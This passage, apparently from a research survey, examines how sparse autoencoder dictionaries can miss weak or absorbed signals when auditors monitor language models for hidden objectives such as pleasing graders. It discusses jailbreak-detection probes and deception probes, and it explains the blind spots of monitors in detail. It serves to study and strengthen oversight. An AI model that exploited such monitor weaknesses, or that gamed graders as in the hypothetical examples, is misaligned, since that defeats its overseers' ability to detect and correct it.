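The dictionaries reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888 and the content FVU is 0.330, so the second term is 0.00112 × 0.330, or about 0.00037. The content error is about one third of the content variance, but it looks about 890 times smaller when divided by the total variance.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU with PC1 bypassed |
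|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.218 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.004 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.255 | 0.243 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.215 |

The Qwen dictionaries have the best total FVU of these four and the Gemma ones have the worst, but the Qwen dictionaries have the worst content FVU.

Massive activations also take up slots that weaker signals could use. These dictionaries allow 64 active latents per token. On Qwen's largest activations, about 63 of the active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1, and on ordinary tokens about 27 were. A weak content latent may therefore compete for far fewer than 64 slots.

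Delisle and Tan's correction, the PC1 bypass, subtracts each activation's PC1 component, trains the dictionary on the remainder, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. It reduced content FVU by 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% on the other models. It also made rankings more stable across random seeds. When they ranked Qwen latents by how much removing each one hurt the model's predictions, the share of the top 50 that recurred with another seed rose from 6% to 99.5% with the bypass. An auditor who can't retrain a dictionary can get most of that stability by leaving PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking, though this doesn't improve the reconstruction.

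Even with the bypass, the dictionaries left 11–28% of the content variance unexplained. They were small (14,336 latents for Qwen) and trained on only 5 million tokens, so a larger dictionary would probably do better. Content FVU is also an average, so missing a faint signal would barely change it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four dictionary designs on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Subhash and Josh, in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, likewise suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful a dictionary is in practice.

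The distortion varies widely among published dictionaries. Content FVU was typically about twice total FVU in Gemma Scope 2, but only 2–5% higher in the first Gemma Scope and in Llama Scope. In Qwen-Scope it was about 99 times higher, but Qwen-Scope's developers had excluded extremely large activations from training. When Delisle and Tan filtered out about 0.8% of activations in a similar way, the two figures were nearly equal. An auditor should therefore compute FVU outside PC1 on the audited model's own transcripts, and record whether the calculation includes the extreme tokens.

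### Latents that respond to the size of an activation

Most modern language models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it, so later layers respond mainly to its direction. A dictionary usually takes the activation as input before this rescaling. If a latent's encoder pattern has length one, the latent's score is the activation's length times the cosine similarity between the activation and the pattern, plus a constant. Before the constant is added, an activation of length 100 with a similarity of 0.2 scores 20. One of length 20 with a similarity of 0.5 scores only 10, although the latent's concept makes up a much larger part of it.

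The cut-off √λ similarly ignores the activation's length. A feature of strength 7 is 10% as long as an activation of length 70 and 1% as long as one of length 700. Dropping it adds 49 to the error in both cases, but after rescaling, the next layer receives it ten times more strongly from the shorter activation. A signal too weak for the dictionary to record can therefore still be quite strong in the next layer's input.

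Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, studied how this affects what a dictionary learns. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, using BatchTopK and 500 million tokens. They then compared the usual score with one that lets training decide how much length should count:

```
score = e^b · ‖x‖^a · cos(x, w) + offset
```

Here x is the activation (after subtracting a constant offset), w is the latent's encoder pattern, and a and b are learned numbers. Setting a = 1 gives the usual dependence on length, while a = 0 ignores length. When all latents shared one value of a, it converged to about 0.26. When each latent had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

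Most latents in the standard dictionary had no close counterpart in the cosine-scored one. These unmatched latents responded mainly to the size of the activation, with 86% of their firing on the largest quarter of activations. They took up so many places among the active latents on those tokens that latents for particular concepts were seldom selected during training and never developed properly.

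Naihin and Stambler tested the new score by probing for labelled concepts in eight datasets, using only the best single latent for each. Average accuracy rose from 66.7% with the standard dictionary to 81.3% with the new one, although both explained about 77% of the variance. They attribute about 87% of the gain to concepts for which the standard dictionary had learned no good latent. Reweighting the standard loss to give short and long activations equal influence closed less than 7% of the gap, which suggests the score itself is the main cause of the improvement.

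The gain was smaller or absent in some settings. The standard dictionary scored 3.5 percentage points higher on sentiment, where the size of the activation may carry useful information. On Gemma 2 2B the cosine score gained only 3.4 points, and it lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, an older form of rescaling. Naihin and Stambler didn't test JumpReLU dictionaries or chat models, which are both common in audits. They also note that the size-related latents may encode something the eight datasets don't measure. The largest gains were in recognizing languages and program code, which are usually easy to detect, so it isn't clear how much the method would help with an objective that produces only a faint signal.

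### Whether a signal this weak can matter

The evidence suggests that a signal too weak for the dictionary to record can still influence the model. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to language models' activations and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The length of the added vector was only weakly related to its effect, which could vary by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on the vector's direction.

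Olmo and colleagues changed TopK to select latents partly by their estimated effect on the model's prediction loss. At the same L0, the modified version's reconstructions preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly better. This change could help the dictionary record some weak but influential signals, but an objective that rarely affects predictions on ordinary text would still have a low estimated effect.

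A later layer can amplify a weak signal with large weights, but the same weights amplify the interference from other features. If the layer receives a + e, where a is the signal and e is the interference, multiplying by 100 gives 100a + 100e, and the signal is no easier to distinguish than before. So there is also a limit to how weak a signal the model can use, although it depends on the interference rather than on λ or k.

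A rough calculation shows that a later layer could detect a signal well below the dictionary's cut-off. Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions and contains 100 other features, each with strength 10, in random directions. Two random directions typically overlap by 1/√4096, or 1/64, so the typical interference is 10 × √100 / 64, or about 1.6. A signal of strength 5 is about three times that, so a later layer could detect it fairly reliably. It would still be well below a dictionary cut-off of 8, and would account for only about 0.25% of the activation's squared length.

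Attention might lower the model's floor further by combining information from many tokens. If the interference were independent across 16 tokens, averaging them would reduce it by a factor of four, and a signal of strength 1.25 on each token would be as readable as one of strength 5 on a single token. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and therefore much of their interference, so averaging would help less. But training may make features that often occur together overlap less than random directions would. Without measurements on a real model, it's hard to say which effect is larger.

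Some evidence also suggests that dictionaries extract less from an activation than they could. A standard encoder estimates all latents in one pass. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) instead estimated them repeatedly, adjusting each latent for what the other active latents already explain. On synthetic data this detected rare features better, and the advantage grew as more features shared the same space. But the method also changed how the dictionary learns, so the gain didn't come from estimation alone. Engels and colleagues got a much smaller gain from better estimation on Gemma 2 9B. With the decoder directions fixed, a more thorough search for latent values reduced FVU by only 3–5% and barely changed the nonlinear error. Their search kept L0 the same, so a weak signal still had to compete for the same number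 of active latents.

Amplification can also help the auditor. If a later layer turns a weak signal into a strong one, a dictionary trained on that layer may record it, so there is good reason to monitor several layers. However, the layer may amplify only the consequence of the objective. A model that weakly represents "graders like extra decimal places" might then strongly represent "write another decimal place", which would give an auditor little reason for suspicion.

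### Comparing probes on the activation, the reconstruction and the error

An auditor can test for this kind of loss with labelled examples of the suspected objective, or of a stand-in concept of similar strength. The auditor runs the model and the dictionary on the examples, saves the full activation, the reconstruction and the reconstruction error for each one, and trains a separate linear probe of the same kind on each of the three sets of vectors. The error vectors are usually much shorter than the activations, so the auditor needs to rescale each set and choose the penalty on large probe weights separately for each. Otherwise the probe may fail on the error only because its values are small.

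| Full activation | Reconstruction | Error | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near chance | The dictionary keeps the signal. A k-sparse probe can show whether one latent carries it. |
| High | Near chance | High | The dictionary drops the signal. |
| High | Lower than full | High | The dictionary keeps part of the signal, perhaps only the strong cases. |
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | The probe finds no linear signal at this layer. Another layer or more examples may help. |

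A probe can score high on the error even when the dictionary missed nothing. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, so the error can contain a faint copy of features that the dictionary did record. The difference between a probe's score on the full activation and its score on the reconstruction is a better measure of loss, and the probe on the error helps locate the missing signal.

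In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes on the activation and on the reconstruction, but did not probe the error. They wanted to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A probe on the full activation scored almost 1.0, even on new datasets and on jailbreaks absent from its training data.

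Using the reconstruction instead lowered performance by only 0.0018 on test examples similar to the training data. The drop was 0.048 on the new datasets and jailbreaks, or 0.039 after the dictionary was further trained on chats. An auditor who tested only on familiar examples would have concluded that the dictionary lost almost nothing. Harmful intent is a strong signal in this model, so the loss could be larger for a weak signal.

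An average can hide this, so the auditor should also sort the positive examples by their score on the full-activation probe and compare detection rates within each quarter, at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the reconstruction probe does well on the strongest quarter and badly on the weakest, a cut-off is the likely explanation. The auditor should not sort by a latent's own value, because every case the latent missed would then be at zero.

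The auditor can also directly estimate how strong a concept's signal must be to make a latent fire, and how strong it must be to change the model's answers. A difference of average activations, like the one used to find the refusal direction, gives an approximate direction for the concept. The auditor adds this direction to ordinary activations at increasing strengths and records the strength at which a relevant latent first fires. The auditor then feeds the same altered activations back into the model and records the strength at which its answers change. If the answers change at a lower strength, the concept may be able to influence the model at strengths the dictionary doesn't record. Artificial additions don't always act like the model's own signals, so the result needs support from natural examples.

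## General latents absorbed by more specific ones

A latent can stay at zero on an input where the model strongly represents the concept, even if the latent's label fits nearly every example on which it fires. Chanin and colleagues call one common cause feature absorption. For example, a latent that seems to detect "starts with S" may not fire on a particular S word because a latent for that word fires instead, and that latent's direction includes "starts with S". An auditor who reads only the general latent's label and strongest examples can't tell which words it misses.

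### Why training favours absorption

A model might represent a parent feature and a child feature as orthogonal unit vectors, p and c, where the child occurs only when the parent does, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". On a token with both features, the activation is p + c, which the dictionary can represent in two ways.

| | Separate latents for p and c | One latent along p + c |
|---|---|---|
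| Latent values | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of values (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

If decoder directions have length 1, the single latent's direction is (p + c)/√2 and its value is √2, or about 1.41. Either penalty is smaller for this latent than for the two separate ones, and in a TopK dictionary, using one latent instead of two frees a place for another. Reconstruction is perfect both ways, so no term in the loss favours the separate latents.

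The dictionary still needs a latent for p on tokens where p occurs without c. That latent must be inactive when c is present, or the decoder would add p twice. An encoder pattern of p − c works because it gives 1 on p alone and 0 on p + c. The latent's decoder direction is still exactly p, so it looks like a detector for p, but it detects p only when c is absent.

Chanin and colleagues prove that training also rewards every step towards this arrangement. They let the degree of absorption, δ, run from 0 to 1:

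```
general latent     encoder p − δc    decoder p
specific latent    encoder c         decoder c + δp
```

On p + c, the general latent has the value 1 − δ and the specific one has the value 1. The reconstruction, (1 − δ)p + (c + δp), equals p + c for every δ. The two values sum to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty falls as absorption increases. The proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1. With its length fixed at 1, the sum becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls as δ increases, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1.

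Comparing probes on the activation, the reconstruction and the error would not reveal absorption, because the dictionary still encodes the signal, but in a latent with a different label.

### The four-feature toy model

Chanin and colleagues tested the idea on artificial activations with four features at right angles to each other. One feature was present in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, a dictionary with four latents recovered all four perfectly.

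In the next setup, the second feature occurred only with the first. The first feature's latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, which was in a fifth of the first feature's occurrences. The second feature's latent took on a direction that combined both features. The dictionary still recovered the other two features perfectly.

When the first feature varied in strength, the result was partial absorption:

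| Strength of general feature | Strength of specific feature | Value of general latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

The specific latent adds a fixed amount of the general direction, and the general latent fires weakly to make up any shortfall. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the general latent exceeds 0.5 would miss every case in which the specific feature is present.

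Absorption can occur even when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. When this happened in 5% of the specific feature's occurrences, the general latent's value on tokens with both features was 0.67. A BatchTopK dictionary, which has no L1 penalty, also showed clear absorption in a slightly larger toy model.

### The latent that misses "short"

In the main experiments on real language models, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. This is a good test because the right answer is known for every word and the model has to use the first letter to answer. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation at the word's token, and looked for the latent in each Gemma Scope dictionary that best matched the probe. The latents did worse than the probes in every dictionary.

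In one dictionary with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to detect "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1). But it didn't fire on "short", although the "starts with S" probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 would have.

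Two ablations show that the model used this contribution. The first set latents to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the wrong ones. Removing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. By itself, this result could mean that the model needed to identify the word. The second ablation removed everything latent 1085 contributed except the part along the probe's direction, and the effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the small "starts with S" component of the "short" latent.

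### How often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues turned this test into a measure called the absorption rate. For each letter, they first find the main latents with a k-sparse probe, adding latents as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps an ordinary split, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L, from counting as absorption. They then collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires, and run ablations on them. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest ablation effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

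```
absorption rate = absorbed words / words the linear probe correctly identifies
```

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including L1 and TopK dictionaries for other models. The rate was higher in dictionaries with more latents and in those with a lower L0. Auditors face a tradeoff with width because a dictionary needs many latents to have one for a rare concept, but each extra specific latent can create another gap in a general one. Raising L0 also involves a tradeoff, since the first-letter latents of high-L0 dictionaries missed fewer words but fired on more of the wrong ones.

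The true absorption rate is probably higher than the measured one. The measure doesn't count a word if the main latent fires at all, or if several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model answers, so ablations at the word have little effect. Absorption may well continue undetected in later layers.

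### Whether an objective could be absorbed

Absorption could affect latents for a hidden objective in the same way, but the spelling experiments don't test this hypothesis. For example, a model might have a general feature for pleasing the grader and several habits that serve that aim, such as adding needless decimal places. If the dictionary has a latent for one of those habits, the general latent could fail to activate wherever that habit appears. A monitor that relies on the general latent would then miss some of the clearest examples of pleasing the grader.

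Absorption requires the habit to usually occur together with the goal in the dictionary's training text. As a rough calculation, suppose the general feature has strength s and is present in a share q of the habit's occurrences. Under an L0 penalty, absorption reduces the penalty by λ on each of those tokens. On the others, the absorbing latent adds a goal direction that isn't there, which increases the error by at most s². Absorption therefore lowers the loss whenever qλ is greater than (1 − q)s². With λ = 64 and s = 10, this happens when q is above about 61%.

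A latent for decimals in general would probably not absorb the goal of pleasing the grader, because most decimal places in ordinary text have nothing to do with a grader. A latent for "decimals added to please the grader" might absorb it, if the model has such a feature. Common habits are the most likely to have their own latents, so the general latent for the goal may be least reliable at detecting the objective's most common forms.

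Some evidence suggests that absorption affects latents that track meaning as well as those that track spelling. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it.

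Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied noun families, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, in dictionaries for the small model Pythia-160m. They use "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which one family latent replaces the latents for its members. Their theory predicts which families are more prone to this. On families they had not used to design their measure, the dictionaries' directions followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another. Random groups of nouns did not show this pattern. However, their preregistered measure, which scored individual latents, depended mostly on family size.

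These results make it plausible that hierarchies of meaning shape dictionaries, but neither study examined goals. Sheshadri and colleagues' model, which learned to seek high scores from reward models, is a natural one to test because its training documents connected many separate habits to one general idea. But the model might represent only the habits, in which case there would be no general feature to absorb.

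### When the surviving information helps

After absorption, the specific latents still carry the signal, so a monitor that reads them could in principle recover what the general latent misses.

On synthetic data, individual latents detected known features less accurately than linear probes did. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known linear features, about two thirds of them arranged in hierarchies. Linear probes on the activations reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, while individual latents of the best dictionaries reached about 0.88. Absorption explains only part of this gap, because the features also overlapped and the dictionaries had far fewer latents than there were features. Nonlinear concepts can't explain any of it, because every feature was a direction by construction.

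A classifier that reads many latents can recover an absorbed signal if it has labelled examples to learn from. An auditor with such examples could also train a probe on the raw activation, which is simpler and usually works better. The information left in the specific latents is more useful to an auditor who reads a ranked list of latents. If a "needless decimal places" latent appears near the top, the auditor may become suspicious even though the "pleasing the grader" latent is inactive.

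It helps much less with an alarm based on latents chosen by label. Nobody listing latents for words that start with S would think to include one labelled "short", and the general concept may be just as hard to recognize in the label of a latent for one habit.

The alarm's reliability may also depend on how many forms the objective takes in each transcript. Suppose the objective shows up as ten equally common habits, three of which have latents that fully absorb the general latent. The alarm would miss 30% of transcripts that contain one habit, but fewer than 1% of those that contain three different habits, because all three would have to be absorbed (3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8). The worst case is a model with only one habit, because if that habit is absorbed, collecting more transcripts doesn't help.

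### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary has fewer specific latents and therefore less absorption. But in *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show a related fault in narrow dictionaries. When two features tend to occur together and only one has a latent, that latent's direction mixes the two.

In the simplest example, the dictionary has one latent. The first feature is present in 25% of samples, and the second accompanies it in a fifth of those. When the first feature is present, the average activation is the first direction plus 0.2 times the second, so including some of the second direction reduces the squared error. The trained latent gave the second feature about a quarter of the first one's weight in both the encoder and decoder. When the features tended not to occur together, the second feature's weight was negative. A stronger L1 penalty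 didn't help in either case.

| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Squared reconstruction error |
| Latents for the two features | Both have one | Only one has one |
| Relation between the features | One occurs only, or mostly, with the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on the latent | Misses particular cases | Mixes in another concept |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |

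Hedging could cause both false alarms and misses. For example, a "deception" latent that includes some of the direction for fiction might fire on harmless novels. If it includes a negative amount of the direction for program code, it would activate less on deception in coding tasks.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging in real models by adding 64 latents to trained dictionaries and continuing training. An old latent that had carried part of a new latent's concept should then shift along the new latent's direction. They tested dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, comparing these shifts with shifts along random directions. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but even the widest dictionaries had some. An auditor therefore can't expect to find a width that avoids both hedging and absorption.

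### Matryoshka dictionaries and other remedies

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every size. If "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one, the general latent has to fire on "short", because the smallest dictionary has nothing else to represent the word's first letter.

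They compared this design with BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still fired on the name.

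The improvement on spelling is large, but it may not carry over to a hidden objective. First letters are common enough to get latents in the smallest dictionary. A general goal that is rare in the training text might get a latent only in the largest dictionary, alongside the latents for the specific behaviors it produces. The nested losses would then not prevent those latents from absorbing the general one.

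The small inner dictionaries are also prone to hedging, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso give the inner reconstruction losses less weight. Making each level's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger level improved several benchmark scores over both standard dictionaries and ordinary Matryoshka ones, while absorption stayed low. One of those benchmarks, targeted probe perturbation, is weak evidence because its scores can get worse as a dictionary trains for longer (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). That audit didn't cover the absorption measure, so the measure's reliability is less well established.

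Auditors can already use existing dictionaries trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that Google used this loss to train its dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, partly to reduce absorption.

Another possible remedy is to make each latent's encoder direction the same as its decoder direction. Absorption requires them to differ, because the general latent's encoder subtracts the more specific feature while its decoder does not. In toy models, tying the two removed absorption completely, even with overlapping features, although the reconstruction was then no longer perfect. This is weak evidence of how well tying would work on a real language model.

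Two methods from 2026 are designed to reduce absorption without losing much reconstruction quality. *C²R* (2026) adds a training term that encourages consistency across samples. With 60 to 120 active latents per token, it had the lowest absorption among the methods that reconstruct well. The paper excludes Matryoshka dictionaries from that group.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary. A specific latent with a parent can fire only if the parent fires, which rules out full absorption between the two. Cao and colleagues report that their dictionaries match or beat the best earlier designs on absorption at many sizes. But if a parent fails to fire on a weak signal, none of its descendants can fire either, which could create a new problem for monitors.

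Cao and colleagues also show that two latents firing together is poor evidence that one is the parent of the other. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for political words fired only when a latent for times of day was weakly active, although the concepts are unrelated. Looking for latents that fire together also misses the pairs that matter most here, because a general latent never fires together with a specific one that has fully absorbed it.

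### Testing one latent for absorption

An auditor with no labelled examples can start by searching the dictionary's weights for latents whose decoder directions are similar to that of the latent under test but whose encoder patterns point away from its encoder pattern. In the worked example with p and c, the two latents' decoder directions have a cosine similarity of +0.71, and their encoder patterns have a cosine similarity of −0.71. In real dictionaries the similarities are usually much closer to zero, and encoders and decoders can differ for other reasons, so the results are only candidates.

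With labelled examples, the auditor can run a fuller test that draws on the spelling experiments and on looser versions of the measure that Chanin and colleagues propose.

1. List the different forms the concept might take, and collect positive examples of each, along with similar examples where the concept is absent. For "pleasing the grader", the forms might include unnecessary decimals, flattery and padding. Keep some examples of every form for testing.

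2. Train a linear probe on the full activations and check that it detects every form. If it misses one, the test can't say anything about absorption in that form.

3. Find the concept's main latents with a k-sparse probe, adding latents until the next one raises F1 by less than 0.03. Include the latent under test even if the probe doesn't choose it.

4. Collect the test examples that the linear probe gets right but on which all the main latents are silent, and sort them by form and by probe score. If the misses are mostly weak examples of every form, the latent's threshold is the likelier cause. If they are strong examples of one form, suspect absorption.

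5. On each missed example, calculate how much every active latent contributes to the probe's direction w. For a latent with value z and decoder direction d, the share is z(d·w) / (x·w), where x is the activation minus the decoder's constant offset. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a case as full absorption if the main latents are all essentially zero and the largest other contributor supplies at least 40% of the total, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.025. If no latent reaches 40%, add up the largest few, since several can absorb a concept together.

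6. Check for partial absorption by comparing the main latents' values with and without each suspected absorbing latent, on examples with similar probe scores. A large drop when the specific latent fires means that an alarm threshold set on other examples may be too high for that form.

7. If the concept has a measurable effect on the model's answers, set the absorbing latent to zero while keeping the reconstruction error, and record the change. Then repeat the ablation but leave the latent's contribution along w in place. If the effect mostly disappears, the model was using the absorbed concept. A null result at a late layer may only mean that attention had already copied the information elsewhere.

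8. Add any absorbing latents to the watch list and measure the false-alarm rate again. A latent for one habit may also fire when the habit is innocent. If that produces too many false alarms, use the linear probe from step 2 as the alarm for this concept instead.

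## Signals spread across many latents

A dictionary can fully represent a concept as a pattern across several latents, without giving it a latent of its own. An auditor can usually still recognize a concept shared by two latents, but if a hundred share it, each one may look normal.

### Feature splitting

A concept that has one broad latent in a small dictionary often has several narrow ones in a wider dictionary, which is called feature splitting. For example, a mathematics latent may be replaced by one for algebra and one for geometry. In absorption, by contrast, the broad latent remains but fails to fire on some instances of the concept.

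The separate latents for capital and lowercase L in the first-letter experiments are a simple case of a signal spread across latents. Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever adding a latent to a k-sparse probe raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold after looking at clear splits, which raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. For the letter N, extra latents raised F1 by almost nothing. Splits were more common in dictionaries with a lower L0.

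They don't regard such a split as a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to recognize. But an alarm has to monitor every part, and the auditor may not know that one is missing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC dropped to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase. An alarm that relied on a latent like this could fail when the model changed language.

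### A signal too thin to see in any one latent

Now suppose that an objective slightly shifts 100 latents in a dictionary of 65,536. Measure each latent in units of its own normal variation (its standard deviation), and assume that the latents vary independently. If the whole signal has a strength of three standard deviations and the 100 latents share it equally, each moves by only 0.3:

```
one latent        shift 0.3              noise 1             ratio 0.3
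sum of the 100    shift 100 × 0.3 = 30   noise √100 = 10     ratio 3
```

A latent with no signal exceeds 0.3 about 38% of the time, so nobody would notice one of these shifts in a single reading. Someone who searches the whole dictionary also has to allow for chance, because testing 65,536 latents at the usual 5% level would produce over 3,000 false findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for each latent to about 4.8 standard deviations.

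Averaging n independent readings, such as one value per transcript, raises a latent's shift to 0.3 × √n. Any given latent needs about 256 readings for an even chance of clearing the bar. About 61 readings are enough for an even chance that at least one of the 100 latents clears it.

The sum of the right 100 latents reaches 3 standard deviations on the first reading. Chance alone produces a value that high about once in 740 readings, and no correction applies because the auditor tests only one sum. But the auditor has to know roughly which latents to add:

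| What the auditor adds up | Shift in one reading (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All 65,536 latents | 0.12 |
| One of the 100 | 0.3 |
| Only 50 of the 100 | 2.1 |
| The 100, plus 100 others with no signal | 2.1 |
| Exactly the 100 | 3 |

The auditor also needs to know which way each latent moves. If 50 rise and 50 fall by equal amounts, a plain sum doesn't change. An auditor who doesn't know which latents move, or in which direction, can add up the squared deviations across the whole dictionary. In this example, that score has an even chance of reaching significance at the 5% level after about 66 readings, but a change in the transcripts' topic would also raise it.

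Real dictionaries are less favourable to pooling than this example. If every pair of the 100 latents had a correlation of 0.1, their sum would be 3.3 times as noisy and the signal would fall from 3 to 0.9 standard deviations. Most latents are zero on most tokens, so their values don't follow a bell curve and the exact cutoff would differ. A small shift may also leave a latent below its activation threshold, so it adds nothing to the sum. But a real signal probably isn't spread perfectly evenly, and a search would find the latents with the largest shares first.

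The k to k + 1 test can also miss a thin signal. The next table compares a thin signal with a clean split, in which each of two latents fires on half of the positive cases and on nothing else. The table assumes equal numbers of positive and negative examples and, for the thin signal, a decision threshold halfway between the positive and negative averages.

| Latents in the probe | F1, clean split in two | F1, signal shared by 100 |
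|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

For the thin signal, the second latent raises F1 by only 0.024. A procedure that stops at the first gain below 0.03 would keep one latent and report no split, although 100 latents detect the concept well. An auditor should therefore test large numbers of latents and compare the result with a linear probe on the raw activation.

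If that linear probe works, its direction w also gives an estimate of how many latents share the signal. For each latent j, take the difference between its average values on positive and negative examples, and multiply it by the overlap between its decoder direction and w. Call the result c_j:

```
effective number of latents = (Σ |c_j|)² / Σ c_j²
```

The effective number of latents carrying a signal is 1 if one latent carries all of it and 100 if a hundred carry equal shares. With few examples, noise from thousands of irrelevant latents inflates this number, so the auditor should check that it stays about the same as examples are added.

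### Concepts that are not single directions

Some concepts need several latents because of their shape. For example, when a model represents a concept on a circle, each latent may cover only one arc.

Deception may have a similar problem. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes earlier work in which probes for false statements confused falsehood with negation. Such a probe scores "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" similarly. The proposed remedy uses two directions, one for truth and one for whether the sentence is negated.

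This two-direction probe gave no consistent benefit in detecting deception by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. At the deeper of two layers, it raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.61 on a test in which the model hides that it knows the user's gender, but lowered AUROC from 0.84 to 0.80 on a test in which the model tries to convince the user of something untrue about itself.

Moustafa and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated the process. On the second test, AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. They conclude that several directions carry the signal. Those directions might represent deception or wording that tends to accompany it, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

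### How latents compare with linear probes

If signals often spread out like this, a classifier limited to a few latents should do worse than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every direction in the activation. Most comparisons find that it does, although there are other possible explanations.

The broadest comparison is by Kantamneni and colleagues, who collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence implies another, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. To imitate a practitioner, they chose whichever method did best on validation data, first with the latent-based probes among the options and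 then without them.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having latent-based probes as an option slightly lowered the average test score. Latents also gave no average benefit under the harder conditions where Kantamneni and colleagues had expected them to help: training sets as small as two examples, rare positives, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. Probes that used more latents did better, as one would expect if a concept is spread across many latents.

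These probes read only the last token of each text. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised the latents' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% of tasks. But when the baselines could also read the whole text, by learning which tokens to weight, the latents' win rate fell to 8.7%.

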